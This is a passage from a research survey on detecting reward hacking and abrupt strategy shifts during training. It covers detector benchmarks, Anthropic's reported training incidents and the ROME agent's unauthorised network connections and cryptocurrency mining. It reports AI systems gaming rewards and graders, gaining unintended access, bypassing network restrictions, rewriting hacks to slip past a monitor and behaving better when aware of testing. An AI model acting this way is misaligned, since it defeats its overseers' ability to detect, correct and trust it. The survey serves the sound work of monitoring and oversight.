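A change in behaviour may be harmless. For reward hacking, developers need to know whether an agent has stopped doing its task, and the reward it trains on doesn't tell them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, separate the proxy reward, which training increases, from the true reward, which measures what the designers want. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

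J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected reward. Switching from π to π′ then looks like progress and makes things worse. They prove that if an agent can choose among all possible policies, including ones that act partly at random, every pair is hackable unless one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies the same way. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a switch, but designers can rarely rule one out just by choosing the reward carefully.

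In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game about flying a plane along a river. For five of these proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, it fell sharply at a capability threshold while the proxy reward rose.

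In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but used the average speed of all cars as a proxy. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so the many cars on the motorway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

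Pan and colleagues call these thresholds phase transitions, but they found them mainly by comparing fully trained agents whose networks differed in size. These comparisons don't show that a single agent would change suddenly during training. In the one experiment that varied training time, on the Atari game, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and later declined. The researchers describe the falls in true reward before their study of the agents' behaviour, so the falls most likely prompted the study (graded "inferred"). Outside a simulation, developers often can't measure the true reward.

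For that situation, Pan and colleagues set a detection task. The detector gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and has to decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. Their own detectors play games with the unknown policy. At regular intervals they take the probabilities P that it gives to each action and the probabilities Q that the trusted policy would give in the same state. One measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

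½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q).

The other, the Hellinger distance, is also zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The detector then takes either the mean or the range of these differences over the game.

The table gives the probability that a detector scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Setting and flaw in the proxy reward | Policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
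|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 16 | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merging, speed in place of journey time | 23 | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 13 | 45% | 60% | 88% |

Every detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task. Both averages nearly failed on the stopped cars, the study's most striking example of hacking. The range did much better there and on COVID, possibly because averaging hides a few moments of strong disagreement. But choosing the right detector would have required already knowing which policies were bad. The samples are also tiny. The first row compares seven problematic policies with three acceptable ones, so reversing the order of a single pair changes the score by about five percentage points.

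In all these settings, a single policy learns in a simulated world where no opponents are learning. In self-play, a trusted policy would soon be out of date. A seeker from early in OpenAI's run had never stood on a moving box, so its choices in that position would be close to arbitrary, and it would mean little if a later seeker's choices were very different. An agent that plays against improving opponents also has to change to keep up, and these detectors measure only how different it has become.

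### Recognising phases by distance

Elliott and colleagues, whose mouse learned to find cheese on a grid, used distances between policies to identify automatically when its strategy changed. The grid allows 14,520 combinations of positions for the mouse and the cheese. A policy assigns a probability to each of four moves for every combination, so the program can treat the policy as a list of 58,080 numbers.

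The researchers defined four phases, three of which matter most in the runs they describe. In the earliest, the mouse moves up half the time and left half the time. In a later phase it heads for the top-left corner and collects the cheese if it can do so on the way. In the final phase it goes straight to the cheese. The program counts a policy π as being in a phase if

min ‖π − p‖ < 0.15 d,

where p ranges over the policies that fit the definition of the phase and d is the largest possible distance from them. The cutoff of 0.15 is small enough to separate the earliest phase from the corner-seeking one, and somewhat different cutoffs would barely change the dates.

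The rule needs a description of every phase, but no labels for individual checkpoints. The researchers found the phases by looking at policies from many training runs, so, like a hand-written counter, this detector can date only strategies that people already know. If the mouse developed a new strategy, the program would report only that the policy fitted none of the phases, which also happens briefly whenever the mouse moves between known phases. A long period with no matching phase could serve as an alarm, but Elliott and colleagues did not test this.

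Their other measurement, the local learning coefficient, requires no list of strategies. It estimates how complex the network's current solution is, based on how quickly performance worsens as the weights move away from their current values. In 25 runs it averaged 28 in the earliest phase, 126 in the corner-seeking phase and 329 in the final one. At each transition it rose rapidly while regret, the gap between the mouse's expected reward and the best possible, fell rapidly.

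A measure like this would be most useful if it rose before the reward changed, but Elliott and colleagues describe the two as changing together. The averages from the 25 runs come from six checkpoints within each phase, so they show that the phases differ but not which quantity changed first. In self-play, a jump in the coefficient might reflect a change in the opponent, because the coefficient depends on how reward varies with the network's weights, and that relationship changes whenever the opponent learns something.

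### Detecting the onset of reward hacking

Most recent work on detecting a change during training concerns reward hacking in language models. These models train without opponents and are rewarded for answering questions or writing programs. Researchers usually plant the flaw that the model will exploit, so they know about the hacking in advance and can measure how early or late a detector responds.

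Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report the clearest case of advance warning in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed these tests but failed the full ones. They asked it whether each program was correct, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and how the program exploited those tests. Other models scored the answers from 0 to 5, and the warning signal was the share of programs for which all three answers scored at least 4.

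In the main experiment, this share passed 35% at about step 124, 40 steps before hacking reached 25% of the model's own answers and stayed there, at about step 164. The signal also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current rate of hacking showed. When fewer than 5% of answers were hacks but the signal was high, the hacking rate 20 steps later averaged 37%, compared with 25% when 15–30% of answers were already hacks but the signal was low.

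The warning came before hacking became widespread, but after the first hack. In one example from the paper, the model exploited a loophole at step 40 by writing an object that registered as equal to whatever the tests compared it with. Checking every answer against the full tests could have found that hack 84 steps before the warning. Beigi and colleagues also call the 35% threshold descriptive. They did not fix it in advance and then test it on new runs, although they report that nearby thresholds give the same order of events.

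The network's internal activity gave an even earlier signal, but the researchers had found the relevant patterns in a checkpoint from step 200, so nobody monitoring the run at step 100 would have had them. In another experiment, the team switched to a reward based on the full tests. Hacking fell to 3% of answers while the warning signal stayed at about 73%, so an alarm would have kept sounding despite almost no hacking. When they restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps. The signal seems to measure whether a model has learned to hack, which makes it useful for judging risk but less useful for identifying when its behaviour changed.

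Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict, before training starts, when hacking will begin. Their simulator tracks, for each training question, the probability of a correct answer, a hack or something else, and learns from earlier runs how each batch of answers changes those probabilities. They fitted it to 10 runs of a small model and predicted when a model about seven times as large would first hack in half of its answers. Over eight training plans, the error in the typical onset averaged 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were off by 23.5%, because onset varies a lot even when the plan stays the same. The simulator could help developers decide when to watch most closely, but it can't predict a new kind of hacking, because it needs earlier runs in which the same kind occurred and a detector that recognised it.

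A detector that isn't given a description of the hack has to form its own hypothesis. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on scores from another language model plus a hidden bonus for a habit, such as praising its own answer. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which both the bonus and the habit's frequency among high-scoring answers passed set thresholds. Because this date depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 combinations and took the most common date. An AI agent then looked for the onset in the training logs without being told about the bonus. They compared the agent with simpler monitors that judged the model's written reasoning one step at a time.

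| Task and rewarded habit | Reference onset (step) | Best agent | Monitor of written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, specific words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, specific words | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Health, blessings | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |

The agent found all six changes and dated five to within 16 steps. The sixth, the format habit, spread so gradually that the 12 combinations gave onsets ranging from step 301 to step 443. Other agents did worse, and one placed the onset of self-praise in the health task 302 steps too early.

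The agent compares answers from early and late in training to work out what changed, then narrows down when. It can therefore identify step 86 only after seeing later steps, so its early dates can't serve as early warnings. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested it on six recorded runs, all of which contained hacking, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm in a normal run. Still, it recovered habits that nobody had described to it, which the other reward-hacking detectors covered here were not asked to do.

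Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor before training began and did not update it afterwards. A separate model wrote examples of honest work and of cheating on programming tasks. The researchers ran these examples through the original model, which almost never cheated, and trained the monitor on that model's internal activity. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning had made cheating common, they tested the monitor on 553 of the new model's answers. It flagged every answer that cheated and 14 that their rules classed as honest. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about exploits, so some of the false alarms may have been useful.

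This is good evidence that a monitor can keep working while training changes the model. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested it on the model at the end of training, so they don't report whether it would give any warning earlier in training. Within a single answer, they find that the model's internal activity starts to shift before the first word that marks the answer as cheating. The monitor also requires someone to anticipate the type of cheating well enough to commission examples of it.

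The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no such examples, the Cluster Separation Index. It flags answers that fall far outside the internal patterns of the reward model, the network that scores them. Like the cumulative sum, it can respond to something new, but it can also flag unusual answers that are not hacks.

### Whether a detector has ever been first

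There appears to be no documented case of an automated detector detecting a self-play strategy shift before people did. The closest is probably DeepMind's Capture the Flag work, in which Jaderberg and colleagues noticed that agents followed their teammates by automatically grouping game clips. But people had to interpret the groups, and the team does not describe an alarm during training. MOHBA's changepoints come from two agents that learned separately rather than through self-play, and the researchers analysed them after training.

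*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a tool that ran during competitive training in another version of Capture the Flag. The agents estimate features that people have defined, such as the positions of the flags and the other players, and use these estimates to choose their actions. The tool periodically disrupts one of the estimates and measures how much the agent's performance drops, which shows what its strategy depends on. In the paper's example, the red team had a negative reward in episode 45 but had found a dominant counter-strategy by episode 55. One red player relied on information about itself, the blue attacker and its home flag, while its teammate relied on both flags and all the other players. The reward curve already showed the swing, so the tool helped to explain a change that a person could have noticed without it.

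Researchers normally test detectors on changes that people have already identified, because otherwise they could not tell whether the detector was right. To show that a detector found a shift before people did, a team would also have to record when somebody first noticed it. The lack of a documented case therefore doesn't show that detectors would fail.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek run would make a good test if enough checkpoints survive. Researchers could set a detector's thresholds using only the stages up to ramp defence, then run it on the later checkpoints to see whether it raises an alarm when the seekers begin to surf. With one checkpoint per million episodes and the burglars' settings, the cumulative sum would give about one false alarm every 340 checkpoints, or about one in the 270 million episodes before surfing appeared. That is few enough for somebody to investigate each alarm by watching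 games.

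## Language-model training: what caught each reported shift

Most of the reward-hacking detectors had to find flaws that researchers had planted, but developers of language models have also reported unplanned changes in behaviour. A few happened in self-play, but most happened in large training runs without an opponent. Language models act by writing text, and many write out their reasoning first, so people and programs have far more to read than a hide-and-seek agent produced.

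### Poker against a copy

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to play both sides of simple text-based games. Their main experiment used Kuhn poker, in which two players each hold one of three cards and bet on whose is higher. The model wrote its reasoning, then its move, and received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A run lasted 400 training steps, or about 25 hours.

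The team measured how often the model beat the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier. For comparison, they trained another copy only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a Google model that stayed the same throughout.

| Training step | Self-play model against its version from 16 steps earlier | Model trained against Gemini, playing Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.3% | 0% |
| 128 | 51.7% | 37.5% |
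| 384 | 50.9% | 62.5% |

Someone who saw only the self-play column would have thought little was happening. Liu and colleagues take the steady 50–52% win rate as a sign that the opponent kept pace with the model. Luck probably contributes too, because with only three cards even a clearly better player may win just over half its games.

The model's reasoning changed a great deal over the same 400 steps. The team used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to look for recurring patterns in the reasoning from 290 games. One was expected-value calculation, or working out the average gain or loss from each option. With the lowest card, for example, calling a bet loses two chips and folding loses one, so folding is better. Such calculations appeared in 15% of games at the start of training and 78% at the end. The model had never trained on maths problems, but the share of its answers to them that used such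 calculations rose from 12% to 28%.

This shift is graded "stated", with another language model as the reader, but that model read output only from steps 0, 128 and 400, and only after training. The rise could therefore have taken five steps or well over a hundred. It is also unclear how much the play itself changed, since a model can write out a calculation and then make the same bet as before.

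### When the model stopped reasoning

The other reported change appeared when Liu and colleagues removed a correction from their training method. In many games one role is easier than the other. Suppose the player who moves first at noughts and crosses averages 0.3 and the second player −0.3. The correction subtracts each role's average from its results, so a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. The program keeps a running average b for each role in each game and updates it after every result R:

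b ← 0.95 b + 0.05 R.

Without this step, the model learned from the raw results, which made training noisier. After about 200 steps, its written reasoning shrank from around 3,500 characters to almost nothing, and it just stated its moves. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse". The model's score on maths problems fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150, and the updates to the network shrank to nearly zero after step 200.

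According to the paper, the model was still learning poker, so its results in the game were probably a poor warning that its reasoning would disappear. Answer length was a much better warning, and any training program can log it without anyone having to predict what the model might do. If the step counts are accurate, the maths score gave an even earlier sign, about 50 steps before the reasoning disappeared.

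The team describes the collapse both as a plunge and as progressive, but gives no figure for how long it took and does not report how they first noticed it. They could have seen it in any of three curves, or by opening a single recent game. They say they tracked invalid moves, game length and the win rate against Gemini throughout training, and do not list answer length.

In the same study, the researchers trained one specialist on each of three games and tested all three on games they had never played. One of these was Pig Dice, in which a player keeps rolling to build up points but loses them on a bad roll. The poker specialist won 91.7% of its games against the other two specialists, and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. A rate that low suggests a systematic mistake, such as never stopping in time, but doesn't show what the mistake was. Someone could probably identify it by reading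 a few games.

### A model that sets its own tasks

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays both sides, inventing programming tasks and solving them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples. A computer runs the code to check each answer, so nobody has to supply tasks or solutions.

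The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The task-setter's reward depends on r, the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1.

A task that the solver completes half the time therefore earns 0.5, and one it completes once in ten attempts earns 0.9. Tasks it always or never completes earn nothing.

This reward makes the solver's success rate hard to interpret. If the task-setter moves from tasks the solver completes 80% of the time to tasks it completes 30% of the time, the success rate falls by 50 percentage points even if the solver hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by also testing their models on fixed sets of questions during training.

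They report three changes in how the models worked. Answers became longer, especially when the task was to find an input, because the model tried one input after another until one fitted. When it wrote programs, it began to include step-by-step plans in comments. It also developed different habits for different tasks, such as recording intermediate results when it predicted an output. The team probably noticed the lengthening in its curves of answer length and the other changes by reading answers, but this is "inferred" in all three cases. They don't say when the habits appeared, and they describe the lengthening as growth over the course of training, so there is little reason to call any of these changes abrupt.

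A version based on Meta's Llama 3.1 model wrote in one answer that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report that such passages appeared occasionally. No score could have revealed it, so somebody probably found it by reading the model's reasoning ("inferred"). The sentence is weak evidence of a strategy shift because it did nothing to help the model solve its task, and only a comparison with Llama before self-play training could show whether that training had made such passages more common.

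### The February rollback

The remaining cases, like most of what developers report about large runs, come from training without self-play. Developers train the model in many environments, each with a task, some tools and a grader, which may be a program or another model. The model has no opponent, but developers add and repair environments during training, so a change in behaviour can still begin with a change in the environments.

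Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a case in which a developer noticed an unwanted change and undid it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published this account a month after disclosing that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company therefore had a reason to show that it had been careful, though it also admits to several failures.

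While training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic staff saw signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The instructions in some environments did mention one, and Anthropic believes the model carried the habit over to the rest. The model also kept piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty.

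Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments so that it would not learn them again.

The reward curve would have been little help in catching the disclaimers. If they were earning the honesty reward, that reward would have risen, and the model would have appeared to be getting more honest. The notes to a reviewer would be easy to count once somebody knew about them, but the count would have to cover only tasks whose instructions don't mention a reviewer, because a search for "reviewer" across all tasks would also pick up reasonable replies.

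Anthropic writes only that "we noticed" the notes. The evidence is "stated", since it consisted of the model's own comments and replies, but whether a person or a monitor saw them first is "not reported". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety assessment published with the model in April, describes an automated review of training transcripts that produced summaries, which researchers read at many points during the run. A program may have shown the notes to a person, or a researcher may have found them while looking into something else. The card's list of behaviours seen in training does not include notes to a reviewer.

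If the checkpoint Anthropic restored predates the habits, and Anthropic rolled back soon after noticing them, then at most three days of training passed between their appearance and their discovery. Few other cases allow even that estimate. Anthropic has not published the length of the run, so what share of training that delay represents is unknown. The habits may have spread within hours or grown gradually over the three days.

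Anthropic also doesn't say how many answers contained the notes, whether the notes themselves earned any reward, how it established that the earlier checkpoint was free of them, or when in February the rollback happened. The date matters because staff began to use an early version of the model widely on 24 February. If the rollback came later, somebody might have seen the notes in everyday work instead of in training data.

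### Late detection and dismissed flags

Anthropic had been slower to detect reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and says it did not notice the tendency until late in training. The behaviour could have begun long before it was detected or only shortly before. Anthropic does not report how it detected the behaviour.

The experience led Anthropic to build monitoring tools. The first were a few classifiers, programs that sort transcripts by type of behaviour, and the company later automated the review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than this system could check them. A person had to make the final decision on every flagged environment, and problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them.

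Staff had also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model that earns or loses reward for its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. That would make the reasoning less useful to monitors like the one OpenAI described in March 2025, in which one model read another's reasoning during training. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, the error exposed the reasoning to the reward program in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes and also affected two earlier models. The company doesn't know how much it changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

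In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged over 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, but Anthropic doesn't report how many environments had each one, so the share flagged for reward hacking could be lower than the total. The share of episodes affected is also unclear, because a flawed environment may have supplied many episodes or very few.

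In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the monitors' correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags were dismissed or how long the delays were.

A hypothetical example shows how much such mistakes can matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and that a monitor flags 90 of them along with 5% of the sound ones. Reviewers receive 135 flags, of which 45, or a third, are false alarms. If they wrongly dismiss one correct flag in ten, nine flawed environments stay in training in addition to the ten the monitor missed, which nearly doubles the number that get through. Reviewers who are under pressure and have learned that a third of all flags are false would probably do worse.

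After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a new classifier to them. It was still tightening the rules for dismissing a flag when it published this account.

### What a model learns from flawed environments

To find out how these flaws could affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that models had hacked in earlier runs or that reviewers had found open to hacking. In simulated tests, the resulting model was willing to break out of its test environment, attack other computer systems and tamper with its own reward. It behaved worse than the same model before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

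The experiment concentrated on flawed environments, whereas a normal run mixes them with sound ones, so it shows what can happen, not what usually happens. It suggests that noticing reward hacking early matters, because a model that has hacked its rewards for weeks may have picked up habits well beyond the original trick, and fixing the environment doesn't necessarily remove them.

Anthropic had found a similar link in a November 2025 study, where measures of misaligned behaviour rose when models learned to hack their rewards. It describes the study as part of a programme that tries to produce misaligned models on purpose. The researchers in both experiments were looking for the change, so neither experiment shows how someone who wasn't looking for it would notice it.

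### Several hundred thousand transcripts

For the review described in the system card, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of Mythos Preview's training. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers then read summaries and some of the transcripts behind them.

The most notable finding was that the model sometimes bypassed network restrictions and fetched data from the internet to shortcut its task. More often, when blocked, it gave itself more access within its test environment than the designers had intended. The table gives the published rates. The last two columns are calculations that use 300,000 as an example of the approximate sample size.

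| Behaviour | Share of episodes | Expected number in 300,000 transcripts | Random transcripts a person must read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining more access than intended | about 0.2% | 600 | 1,500 |
| Trying to get round network restrictions | about 0.05% | 150 | 6,000 |
| Succeeding | about 0.01% | 30 | 30,000 |

A researcher who read 50 random transcripts a day would need four months to have a good chance of seeing one attempt, and well over a year and a half for a success. But at a success rate of 0.01%, a run of 100 million episodes would still contain 10,000 successes, each of which could teach the model that the shortcut works.

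The grade for both behaviours is "stated". A language model picked out the transcripts and people interpreted them. Anthropic doesn't say when in the run the review first found either behaviour, or whether anyone already knew about it.

These rates are averages over most of the run, so they can't show whether the behaviour appeared abruptly. An average of 0.01% could mean that the model succeeded in 0.01% of episodes throughout, or that it succeeded in 1% of episodes during one hundredth of the run and in none at any other time, which would be a brief but very abrupt shift. Weekly rates would distinguish the two, and the transcripts needed to calculate them must have existed.

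The true rates may also be higher, because a monitor misses some cases. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, the monitor caught about 90% of the types often enough to rate them as severe problems. It had trouble with models that completed only the graded part of a task, and with wrong answers that sounded confident enough to convince a grader. Both look like ordinary work to a reader who sees only a summary. Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to rewrite some hacks that the monitor had reliably caught. The monitor still rated all of them as severe problems after one rewrite. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard, because it does not train its models against the monitor.

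### Signals inside the network

Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview's internal activity during training, using a tool that breaks the activity into recurring patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers listed concepts in advance, including deception, reward hacking and distress, and identified the patterns that matched them. At regular intervals, a program sampled new transcripts and flagged those in which one of these patterns was more active than in 99% of a reference set.

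At this threshold, each pattern would falsely flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts, or about 3,000 in a sample of 300,000. Another program therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups with an innocent explanation, such as a story in which a character tells lies. People then read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

In one flagged episode, the model searched its environment for information about how its work would be graded and eventually found it. A pattern linked to strategic manipulation was active while it searched. In another episode, the model lacked a tool it needed because the designers had made a mistake. It found a different way to get nearly the same result, and a pattern linked to guilt was active as it planned this. Someone who read only the transcript of the second episode might have seen a sensible solution to a technical problem.

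Anthropic states that it found these episodes with an automated monitor followed by a human reader. It presents them as individual examples of what the method can find and does not date the start of either behaviour. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor revealed, so this monitoring was closer to practical use than the probes of AlphaZero's network, which researchers ran only after training.

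### Behaviour that appeared only in use

This monitoring did not prepare Anthropic for the model's worst behaviour. Before letting staff use an early version as an agent in their daily work, Anthropic gave a small group 24 hours to look for serious problems. The group found no sign of hidden goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning actions were found later, in monitored use within the company, so the grade is "stated".

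Anthropic gives several reasons why the 24-hour test missed them. The worst behaviours were rare and tended to occur in long pieces of work, which were hard to imitate in automated testing. The short deadline also encouraged people to concentrate on obvious failures. In later use, automated monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses, so a tester who read a few thousand would probably have seen none.

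Anthropic writes that it had seen "loosely-analogous forms of reward hacking" during training, but that it was unclear how they would carry over to real use. When it first made the model available to staff, it was "not aware of the level of risk". The company had therefore noticed the behaviour in training without recognising what it might lead to. A faster monitor would have given the warning earlier but would not have made it easier to interpret.

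### An alert from the firewall

The clearest case in which an automatic alarm came first involved ROME, a programming agent developed by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic suggested that a program was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, states that the first signal came "not from training curves" but from these alerts, so its grade is "stated".

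At first the team treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals, in several runs. The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the alerts consistently matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the agent taking the steps that caused the traffic. In the most serious instance, it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. It had also used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency.

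The matching times are good evidence that the agent was responsible, and the logs make an outside intruder unlikely. There is less evidence about why it did these things. The agent was not asked to mine or make outside connections, and it did not need to do either to complete its tasks. Unless these actions increased its reward, they don't count as reward hacking in the sense used here. The team calls them side effects of learning to use tools through reinforcement learning.

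It is also doubtful that this was an abrupt strategy shift. A burst of alerts can come from a new behaviour or from an old one that has broken a firewall rule for the first time. The violations followed no clear pattern over time, which fits a rare, intermittent behaviour better than a strategy that took over. The team doesn't say how many episodes contained violations.

The firewall applied fixed rules about what the servers could do, so it was not a change detector either. Its designers presumably had human intruders and faulty software in mind. This helped, because the rules did not depend on anyone predicting what a programming agent might learn. However, the firewall could detect only behaviour that reached the network, so it would have missed notes to an imaginary reviewer or numerous disclaimers.

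The team responded by assembling training examples in which an agent handles a security risk safely. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the paper came out in December 2025 and the team revised it in January. Two months later, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that neither the researchers nor Alibaba had immediately responded to its questions. The team has not said which morning the first alerts arrived or how long it then took to trace them to the agent.

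## What a monitor of a frontier training run needs

A firewall caught ROME because the agent broke a rule about network traffic. Most strategy shifts break no such rule, so to notice them, a developer must also monitor what the model writes and how it earns its reward. Some methods from games would help, but the differences between a frontier run and hide-and-seek or Go change what a monitor can catch.

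### How frontier runs differ from games

A frontier run covers many tasks at once, which makes a new strategy harder to notice. Suppose a model trains in 1,000 environments and learns to cheat in 80% of the episodes in one of them. The cheating rate for the whole run rises by only 0.08 percentage points. A separate curve for each environment would show the jump clearly. But even with the strictest cumulative-sum threshold considered earlier, monitoring 1,000 curves would produce a false alarm about every 19 checkpoints. Variety makes a habit easier to notice when the habit spreads to tasks where it makes no sense, as the notes to an imaginary reviewer did in Anthropic's February run.

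Readable transcripts make strategy shifts easier to notice. A seeker in hide-and-seek didn't explain why it was dragging a box towards a ramp, but a language model often writes down what it is trying to do. That explanation can also mislead a monitor. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious incident, because they accepted the model's repeated statement that it was in a simulation. Other copies of the same model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown single results from the transcript without the earlier context. This is a reason to have one reviewer read only the actions and their results, and another read everything.

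Automatic graders make strategy shifts harder to notice. In hide-and-seek, the reward depended directly on whether a seeker could see a hider, but a language model can also raise its score with bad answers that the grader wrongly passes. One remedy is to mark a small sample of answers with a stricter grader that isn't used in training. If the usual grader passes 60% of answers one week and 80% a month later, while the stricter one passes 55% both times, someone should read the answers to check whether the model is exploiting the usual grader.

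The number of episodes to monitor has changed less than it seems. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents played nearly 500 million games, about as many as the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched in September 2026. But a viewer could spot a common hide-and-seek strategy in a handful of games, while the behaviour that worries frontier developers may occur in one episode in 10,000. Transcripts can also be far longer than games, and the runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Rare behaviour is therefore harder for people to find among so many episodes, although the large number makes it easier for a program to measure small changes in how often the behaviour occurs.

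The last difference, which has no counterpart in games, is that a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. This makes harmful behaviour harder to notice. In a simulation based on one of the incidents, an older Claude model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer ones did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

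A monitor that reads ordinary training episodes avoids part of this problem, because it records what the model did to earn its reward, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. But it can't show what the model would do in situations outside training.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

A monitor of this kind works in stages. A program records the episodes, a screen that uses little compute picks out suspicious ones, a language model reads those, and people judge what remains and decide what to do. Each stage receives only the episodes that the previous stage passed on.

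Anthropic's search for security incidents failed at the start of this chain. In July 2026, staff set out to examine about 141,000 transcripts in which they thought Claude could have reached the internet. They wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so they relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. The omission came to light in August, while staff were assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

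No improvement in the later stages could have made up for this. If 90% of relevant transcripts reach the screen, the screen flags 95% of the real cases among them, and the reviewing model keeps 90% of those, the whole process catches

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 77%

of the cases, even before a person has made a mistake.

Anthropic then collected a much broader set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning episodes, many kinds of evaluation and the logs of agents that had worked for other agents. A simple scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. A person reading one transcript a minute, day and night, would need more than 900 years to read the full collection and about 17 years to read the part that Claude read.

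The scan found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A method that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the time. These four were also unusually alike, since the same outside partner built all the tests in which they happened.

The screen suited its purpose because a model that reaches the internet usually leaves an address in the transcript. A search for addresses would find few of the strategies described in earlier sections. A model doesn't leave an address when it piles caveats onto an answer or writes a program that passes only the tests it will face. To find those strategies, a developer would need a different screen for each, or a model that reads a random sample of transcripts without being told what to look for.

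### Why most alarms are false

Screening for rare behaviour produces mostly false alarms, even when the screen is good. Let p be the share of episodes with the behaviour, s the share of those that the screen flags (its recall), and f the share of other episodes that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is then

s p / (s p + f (1 − p)).

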